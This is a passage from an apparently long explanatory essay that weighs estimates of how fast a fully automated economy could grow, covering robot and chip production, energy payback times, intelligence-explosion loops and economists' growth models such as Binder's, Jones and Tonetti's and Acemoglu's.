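These figures include a correction that Binder made in May 2026, which raised his figures for the cost of robots and computing and moderately lowered the growth rates. He also repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he considers unreliable, doubling times ranged from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, so the result isn't peculiar to the United States.

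In an economy growing at this speed, machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

### Why the older loops had no such effect

The loop gain in the price model stays below one because part of the cost of every input goes to things the technology doesn't make, and historically much of that part was labour. In Clark and Jacks's accounts, mining labour alone made up 42% of the cost of coal, and improving the steam engines that pumped the mines did not add miners or change how fast they could cut coal. Chip design software saved engineers' time but did not add engineers, and people still built the fabs.

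In Binder's economy, nearly everything that goes into a machine comes from other machines. The combined gain of all the feedback loops approaches one, and growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Rich countries now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because they would have nobody to staff extra factories. Most of their investment replaces worn-out capital.

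The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. Binder's result therefore doesn't depend on r, the returns to research, or on whether new ideas are getting harder to find.

### Starting from the present economy

No country's economy has the mix of industries that Binder's growth rate requires. In a later part of the series, he uses a simplified table of 71 industries to calculate the fastest way for the current American economy to reach that mix without reducing anyone's consumption.

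The machinery and metal industries can double their production within months because they start so small. Energy production takes longer to double because the industry is large and power plants need a lot of capital. If factories run around the clock and new capital starts working at once, energy production doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes an average of six months to start working and half of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and reusing their parts would shorten the doubling time by a few months at most.

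The first years would resemble the memory market of 2026. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

The model assumes a planner who knows what every industry will need and builds it without hesitation, whereas real producers hesitate, as memory makers did in 2026 despite very high prices. Four years is therefore close to the best case for this set of production methods. But a slow start need not delay growth for long. In a simpler model, Binder finds that if investors put only 0.1% of national income a year into a fully automated sector, total output doubles in about twelve years.

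### Why the rate was higher in 1947

Binder also applied the free-labour calculation to older American tables and found that von Neumann's self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947. Output per worker rose greatly over those seventy years, largely because each worker had more equipment. But the self-reproduction rate depends on output per unit of capital, which fell.

Suppose, for illustration, that an old steel mill has $1 million of equipment and fifty workers, and a modern one produces the same amount of steel with $2 million of equipment and five workers. An owner who pays wages will choose the modern mill. If labour is nearly free, the same $2 million would build two old mills and produce twice as much steel. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a person's work for about 8% of the current wage, which would make many old methods the cheaper choice again.

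He therefore allowed each industry to use the methods of any of five years between 1947 and 2017 if its products were similar enough to compare, which was true of 97 of the 398 industries. He also removed offices, payroll departments and other things that exist only because firms employ people. Even if he counts only goods he can compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, the economy doubles in a little over seven months.

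Binder's estimate of the doubling time falls to about five months if he also includes goods that he can compare only roughly, and assumes better management and lighter, shorter-lived equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in thirty years, so it has little reason to build machines that last that long. But the possible savings on each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements. Binder's overall range is four to eight months if production methods are chosen anew, and the eight-month end is much better supported.

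### Why energy sets the pace

The next table gives Binder's payback times in days. In the right-hand column, electricity replaces fossil fuels throughout the economy, and all of that electricity comes from large solar plants like today's. Both columns leave out offices and other capital that only human workers need, so growth is faster than in the first calculation.

| Industry | Existing energy supply | Solar-powered economy |
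|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electricity generation | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Compute | 10 | 10 |
| *Doubling time of the whole economy* | *220* | *527* |

With the existing energy supply, electricity's payback time is only slightly longer than that of machine tools, and no single industry comes close to determining how fast the economy grows. Switching to solar power makes electricity by far the tightest limit on growth. A gas plant takes few resources to build for the power it delivers because most of its energy arrives later, as fuel. A solar plant needs nearly all of its energy input before it produces anything, and every other industry needs electricity to expand. Solar electricity's payback time of 572 days limits growth to 64% a year, and the whole economy grows at 48%.

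The calculated payback time is somewhat longer than the roughly one year that engineers measure for solar panels, but it also counts the energy used further up the supply chain. It still leaves out some of what a solar economy would need. In the first part of the series, adding four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs cut growth from 68% a year to 45%, and Binder agrees with a reader that four hours would not be enough. With nuclear power instead of solar, growth was 50% a year.

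With the existing energy supply, compute has the shortest payback time in the table. If AI did all the work along the supply chain, a data centre would take about ten days to supply the computing needed to build another. The payback time is short because computing would be a small part of what it takes to make chips and buildings, and it doesn't mean that anyone could build a data centre in ten days.

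### A solar plant that lasts a year

Current solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive decades outdoors. With help from Claude, Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic film about as thin as the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and robots would roll them out and staple them to the ground. Two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, would generate the electricity. A square metre of panel would weigh about 100 grams. Batteries that charge by turning rust into iron, and discharge as the iron rusts again, would store power for the night.

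Building the panels, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line takes 0.9 megajoules per watt of average output. Nearly two-thirds of that goes into cables, converters and the power line. Each watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. If we also count the energy needed to build the factories and the time they take to start up, the system could double about every 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as existing ones do, doubling would take 32 days, before allowing for delays.

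No one has built such a system. Laboratory cells of this type have reached the efficiency it needs, but the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year. To supply 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's current energy use, the panels would also need at least 60% more caesium than known reserves contain. Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

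Binder calculates that if energy were completely free and other industries kept their existing methods, growth would rise from 115% to about 150% a year. The economy would still take five and a half months to double, rather than weeks. Steel mills and machine tool makers would then limit growth, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy.

His results thus rest on very different kinds of evidence.

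| Result | Doubling time | Evidence for the production methods |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, with delays | 9 to 14 months | Accounts of operating plants |
| First doubling of energy production | About 4 years | The same, plus an ideal planner |
| Solar-powered economy | 17 months | Existing solar plants |
| Methods rechosen for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months | Past and present plants, plus guesses about redesign |
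| One-year solar system alone | 13 to 16 days | A design never built |

Every row also assumes robots that can do any physical job, and those don't exist yet.

### Chips inside a broad industry

Binder's tables may make chip factories look cheaper than they are. The tables cover 398 industries, but his capital figures cover only about 70 broader groups, so he gives each industry its group's average. He therefore treats a leading-edge fab as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than the average electronics maker, and many electronics makers mostly assemble parts. The tables also date from 2017, before chipmakers used EUV lithography in volume production.

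Binder's test with higher costs gives a rough idea of how much this could slow growth. He made robot bodies ten times as expensive and assumed that replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. In the revised figures, growth with round-the-clock shifts falls from 79% to 46% a year, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5, although Binder writes in his article that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. More expensive chips alone would slow growth less, because the test also raises the cost of robot bodies.

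Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain is uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. If replacing a worker took 100 times the computing he thinks most likely, which his range allows, the hardware would cost about $330,000 per worker. At the $70,000 a year that Binder uses for a worker's pay, the hardware would take nearly five years to pay for itself.

Whether the supply of lithography machines would hold back automation depends mostly on how efficient the AI is. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects these machines to become the final limit on AI computing by 2030, at perhaps 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year, according to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). Binder's servers draw 12 kilowatts each, so 200 gigawatts would run nearly 17 million of them, enough to replace about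 2.2 billion workers. If AI needs 100 times as much computing per worker, the same supply would replace only 22 million, even if nobody used the chips for anything else.

After the first wave of automation, chip output would have to keep doubling along with everything else. An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States doubts it could. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the engineer estimates that leading-edge capacity would grow by 17 or 18% a year over the next two to three years, up from 14%, if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and also controlled capable humanoid robots. The gain would be small because lithography machines take months to assemble, engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail, and fabs have already automated nearly everything except repairs.

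The engineer calls this estimate a guess, and it may be too low. ASML already plans to make 30% more EUV machines in 2027 without any such AI. The estimate also covers a period when robots would have barely begun to build new fabs and suppliers. But even if chip output grew 30% a year, it would fall far behind Binder's economy.

Readers have raised this problem with Binder, who replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to limit its growth, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by being larger. This is a good answer for an economy that already has enough mirror workshops and fabs, but it is less convincing for the first few doublings, when the economy still has to build them. Binder says he hasn't studied the chip industry in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

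### Delays, oil and consumption

Because builders use materials throughout a project, the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder's assumed six-month delay for buildings therefore corresponds to a one-year project. One year is optimistic for an American fab, which takes more than two, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. If the average delay were two years for every building and six months for all equipment, growth would still be 46% a year, compared with 79% with no delays.

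A later calculation uses separate delays for each industry and comes out slightly faster, at 68% a year. But it assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and cuts most production times to a third. An advanced chip would then spend about one month in the fab instead of three. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and some of that time goes to chemical and physical processes that more intelligence might not shorten.

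Metals are a smaller problem. If the economy grew fivefold, miners would have to use copper ore half as rich as today's, and each ton of copper would need about twice as much mining equipment. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, can often replace copper. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower growth by only about two percentage points.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and can probably recover another 1.5 trillion. Binder calculates that doubling the world's capital stock with current methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, so a fivefold increase would be impossible. Coal could last much longer, and chemical plants can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate. For any growth beyond the first doubling or two, the slower results for solar and nuclear power therefore matter more than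 the fossil-fuelled ones.

Consumption lowers growth more than any of these. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He argues that competition would keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow by 80% a year, then after two years one that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of one that reinvested half. People could also find uses for the output, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the current production of physical goods. Competition is a reason to expect that some countries would invest heavily, but we can't infer from it how much they would invest.

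### Work that people still have to do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" restrain explosive growth. When production needs many different tasks, the ones that machines can't do limit total output, however cheap the others become. The chipmaker faces the same problem when its AI bill falls but its other costs don't.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it. Production could then grow twentyfold, a little over four doublings, before it needed more people. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic is right if workers can switch jobs quickly. But if the remaining task is aligning an EUV mirror, very few former lorry drivers or bookkeepers could take it over within four years. Tasks that need rare skills could therefore slow growth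 much earlier than in his example.

He has a similar answer to the objection that governments would restrict the robots. If one state or country banned them, the factories would go up in another, which would soon be much richer. This may be true of steel and machinery, but it is less true of advanced chips, because few companies can make the equipment needed to produce them. American export controls have already left Huawei short of chips despite China's plentiful electricity, so a few governments acting together could slow an automated economy considerably.

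Everything in the series depends on full automation. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Robot hardware is more advanced than robot control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over fifty years, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing every remote job and that his attempts to automate his own have failed.

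Introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo writes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables don't show when a robot will be able to replace a seal in a lithography machine. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but most of those on solar farms are still on trial, even though the work there is unusually repetitive.

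## Growth models and forecasts of a chip and energy loop

How fast an automated chip or power industry would grow depends on things nobody can observe yet, such as how much of chip research is thinking and how well robots will build fabs. Economists and forecasters therefore make assumptions and work out what follows. Their results range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to incomes that become mathematically infinite before 2060.

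### Odds for three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought give the most explicit odds in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Besides the chip technology and chip production loops, they consider a software loop, in which AI finds better algorithms and training data for AI. For each loop, they estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the work in it and the other two loops made no progress.

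| Loop | Work AI would have to do | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running fabs and their supply chains | About 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

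These odds leave out regulation and conflict, so the authors consider actual acceleration less likely than the table suggests. The slowest loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as much, while research usually gets harder as it advances. Davidson and MacAskill make the same argument in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

The chip technology figure starts from the historical r of about 5, but AI would supply only the thinking, not the laboratories and test wafers. If thinking contributes half of chip research (φ = 0.5), rφ is 2.5 and progress accelerates. If it contributes only a fifth, rφ is 1 and progress stays steady. The essay doesn't quantify this correction, but argues that the return would fall and probably stay above 1. The 65% is the authors' confidence in that judgement. Someone who thinks experiments contribute nine-tenths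 of chip research could accept the same historical data and expect no acceleration.

The return on research must also fall as chips approach their physical limits. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings of performance. At the historical rate of five doublings of performance per doubling of cumulative research, chipmakers would achieve that improvement after only four doublings of research. The historical rate can therefore describe only the early part of the loop.

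### How the loops add up

Two loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. In a simple version, the amount of AI research depends on software efficiency multiplied by the amount of computing hardware, and progress accelerates if the loops' values of rφ add up to more than 1. Suppose AI does all software research, with an r of 0.8, the low end of the range that Forethought quotes from Epoch AI. The software loop's value is then 0.8, so it would slow down on its own. If AI also does 5% of chip research, with an r of 5, the chip loop adds 0.25. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates.

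*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition of this kind for a network of research fields that help one another. Its model adds an economic feedback in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

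OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken about 40 months from first hiring to large-scale supply. Two development cycles of that length would take more than six years, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from software, or AI would have to shorten the cycle considerably.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. If the separate odds of 50% and 65% for the two research loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be more than 82%. The lower figure of 75% suggests that Forethought thinks the two loops would fail to accelerate for similar reasons, such as steeply diminishing returns to thinking.

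The order of events matters a great deal in their scenarios. In a gradual scenario, software and chip research aren't enough to speed up AI progress, which stays at about its 2020–2024 pace until new fabs and robots gradually accelerate it. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to build fabs. The hardware loops start with short lags only in the rapid scenario.

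### How fast robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots and the factories that make them. They assume current physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

The first method compares manufacturers' annual output with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they needed about two years to produce as much as their capital was worth. Running factories day and night and managing them better could cut this to a year or less. The method makes the strong assumption that a dollar of food or medicine is equivalent to a dollar of machine tools.

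The second method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of a factory, because the owner spreads the cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, each year's robots have to pay for a new set of factories. For factories that owners now pay off over ten years, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would also replace the human labour in making robots.

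Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of a "few years", while Binder's much more detailed calculation gave 9 to 14 months with existing production methods. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth could speed up before robots do most of the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could watch human workers through cameras and tell them what to do. They estimate that better workers, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. That seems optimistic for fabs, because much of the difference between average and top firms comes from equipment and products, which instructions can't supply.

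Robots would also get cheaper with experience. Based on learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If this takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and infinitely many doublings would take six years in total. If the first doublings take two years each and the growth rate doubles only after every five, the total is 20 years. In practice, construction time would slow the doublings long before those limits were reached. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that machines could make advanced chips that quickly.

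### Machines that make machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which machines can do all human work. In the simplest model, output is AK + BL, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, K is the stock of machines, B is what each worker produces and L is the number of workers. Workers no longer limit output, so it grows exponentially as machines accumulate, even if A never improves. If research also raises A, the growth rate rises.

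Scarce natural resources weaken this result. Suppose resources receive 5% of income and machines the other 95%, and these shares stay constant. A 1% improvement in productivity then eventually raises output by 20%, because some of the extra output is invested in machines that produce still more. The multiplier of 20 comes from the price model's formula, 1/(1 − 0.95), with the machines' share of income as the loop gain. Machines now receive about a third of income, so the multiplier is only 1.5. If productivity improves by 1% a year, full automation would therefore raise long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

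If a resource is both essential and fixed in supply, its share of income rises towards 100% and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. Power lines or lithography machines could still run short in the meantime.

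In another model they review, machines can replace people in making machines but not in caring for patients or teaching children. The stock of machines could then grow very fast while many services grew slowly. A chip and energy loop would therefore need AI to automate only the industries that build fabs and power plants, and their suppliers, rather than the whole economy.

### Compute as an investment

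Trammell and Korinek mostly take the arrival of capable machines as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes it depend on investment. In the first of its three parts, spending on chips, fabs, data centres and research on hardware and software produces "effective compute", which is computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each task. The third calculates the economy's output, some of which goes back into compute.

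GATE makes rapid expansion expensive through adjustment costs, which roughly stand in for the years it takes to build fabs. The model also includes limits on energy, hardware efficiency and the heat that computing releases into the environment. Users can change many of the assumptions, so GATE is more a tool for comparing them than a single forecast.

Two simplifications in GATE probably make its projected growth too fast. The model doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so enough compute automates mirror polishing just as it automates bookkeeping. In the standard version, a planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment, much as in Binder's model of the transition, though optional settings add uncertainty and underinvestment in research. GATE also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, an omission that lowers its projected growth.

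Many models still don't treat chips as a separate research field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists hardware among the extensions still to make, along with measuring the returns to research when growth isn't steady. The lack of that measurement affects every forecast that uses the historical r for chips.

### Weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to weak links, the essential tasks that machines can't yet do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these essential tasks.

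Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much automation mattered in the past. In their model, a company automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, but it pays off later because machines improve faster than people, by about 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business since 1950.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if companies had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the third of tasks they already did, until those tasks cost almost nothing. People would still have done the other two-thirds, which would have made up nearly all costs. Total factor productivity would have grown by about 0.2% a year between 1950 and 2023 instead of 1.2%, losing 87% of its growth over the period.

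The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did at different dates. If automation was actually half as fast, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the explanation accounts for almost nothing. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The loss is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with 0.5, and in the second case productivity would have fallen.

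Computers are an exception. Freezing automation in the computer industry in 1987 would have removed only about 20% of its later productivity growth, according to the same method. The 20% figure is a lower bound, but it fits the evidence that computers improved largely for reasons other than automated design.

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern seen in private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Bayesian Investor (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario now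 reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation could come sooner.

Even the slow scenario comes close to the threshold for explosive growth. The model combines its feedbacks into a single number, Φ, which works much like a loop gain and has a threshold of one. Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario and about 2 in the fast one. When Φ is below one, long-run growth equals population growth multiplied by Φ/(1 − Φ). With population growth of 1%, the slow scenario therefore reaches 19% a year. The economy takes more than a century to get there, so a powerful feedback loop could be very hard to detect for decades.

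### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks people do, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task would become about 14% cheaper. Using Hulten's rule, he multiplied the three figures to get a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

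These inputs rest on early evidence. The savings, for example, came from studies of AI assistance with writing and customer service, not of agents that design processors. Doubling all three numbers makes the gain eight times as large, or about 0.5 points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti.

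Acemoglu's calculation could not produce an input loop even with much higher numbers, because it counts the saving on each task once and leaves out any effect of AI on research, including research on chips. It is a reasonable way to estimate what a given AI system is worth to the economy, but it assumes there is no acceleration, so it can't rule it out.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | Tasks machines do | Substitution | Investment |
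|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | All production | Machines can replace people | A share of output |
| GATE | More as compute grows | Set by the user | Chosen by an ideal planner |
| Jones and Tonetti | 81% in 2023, then rising | Elasticity of 0.3 | 20% of output |
| Acemoglu | AI automates about 5% more in ten years | Fixed saving per task | Little change |

Investment has a large effect on growth once machines can do all the work. Jones and Tonetti start with capital worth 2.5 years of output and assume that 5% of that capital wears out each year. If output per unit of capital stayed the same, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by 3% a year, and one that invested 80% would grow by 27%. Models that fix investment at its current share of output therefore leave out much of what makes Binder's automated economy grow so fast.

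Most of the named forecasts of hardware limits reflect delays in expanding capacity. Dylan Patel's forecast for lithography machines depends on how slowly ASML and Zeiss can expand, and the Samsung engineer's forecast for chip capacity covers only two to three years. Both are compatible with rapid growth later.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold research back. Even if AI did all the thinking in chip research at no cost, the speedup could still vary enormously depending on how much the other tasks slowed it.

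### One case with two values

Suppose that half of the cost of chip research goes on thinking and half on experiments, and that AI makes thinking free and unlimited. Laboratories and test wafers keep growing by 7% a year, the historical rate for chip research as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's formula for making a share s of the work free is

increase in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With s at one-half and σ at 0.3, chip research rises only 1.35-fold, because experiments hold it back. With σ at 0.75, it rises eightfold.

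At 7% growth, cumulative research doubles in ten years. It grows 2.4-fold if annual research is 1.35 times as high throughout, and 9.1-fold if annual research is eight times as high. Raising the growth factor for cumulative research to the power of r gives the improvement in chips. The second row of the table uses a lower r of 2.5, on the assumption that half of past progress came from outside the chip industry and continues as before.

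| Returns to research | No AI | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5 | 33-fold | 74-fold | 63,000-fold |
| r = 2.5 | 33-fold | 50-fold | 1,400-fold |

Ten years of unlimited thinking would make chips at most about twice as good as they would otherwise have been with the lower elasticity, and at least 40 times as good with the higher one. Most of that larger gain would require new manufacturing methods, since Forethought expects only about a 100-fold improvement from current ones. Fabs would need time to adopt the new methods.

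Progress doesn't keep accelerating in either case, because AI doesn't supply the experiments. With r at 5 and the higher elasticity, chip performance at first doubles every three months instead of every two years, but after ten years a doubling again takes more than a year. To sustain the faster pace, AI and robots would also have to build laboratories and run test wafers.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for chip research. The etching experiment at Lam Research gives a hint: engineers working with an algorithm reached the target at half the cost of the best engineer working alone. If AI halved the number of experiments needed throughout chip research, the same laboratories would achieve twice as much. In this example, that corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and, with r at 5, to a roughly 250-fold improvement in ten years. But one simulated manufacturing step is weak evidence for a whole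 industry, and the algorithms of 2023 were far from unlimited thinking.

The larger results also assume that eight times as much research is eight times as useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that any number of researchers can work in parallel without becoming less effective. Its author still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Parallel work could be more limited in chip research, where many AI researchers may have to wait for results from the same test wafer.
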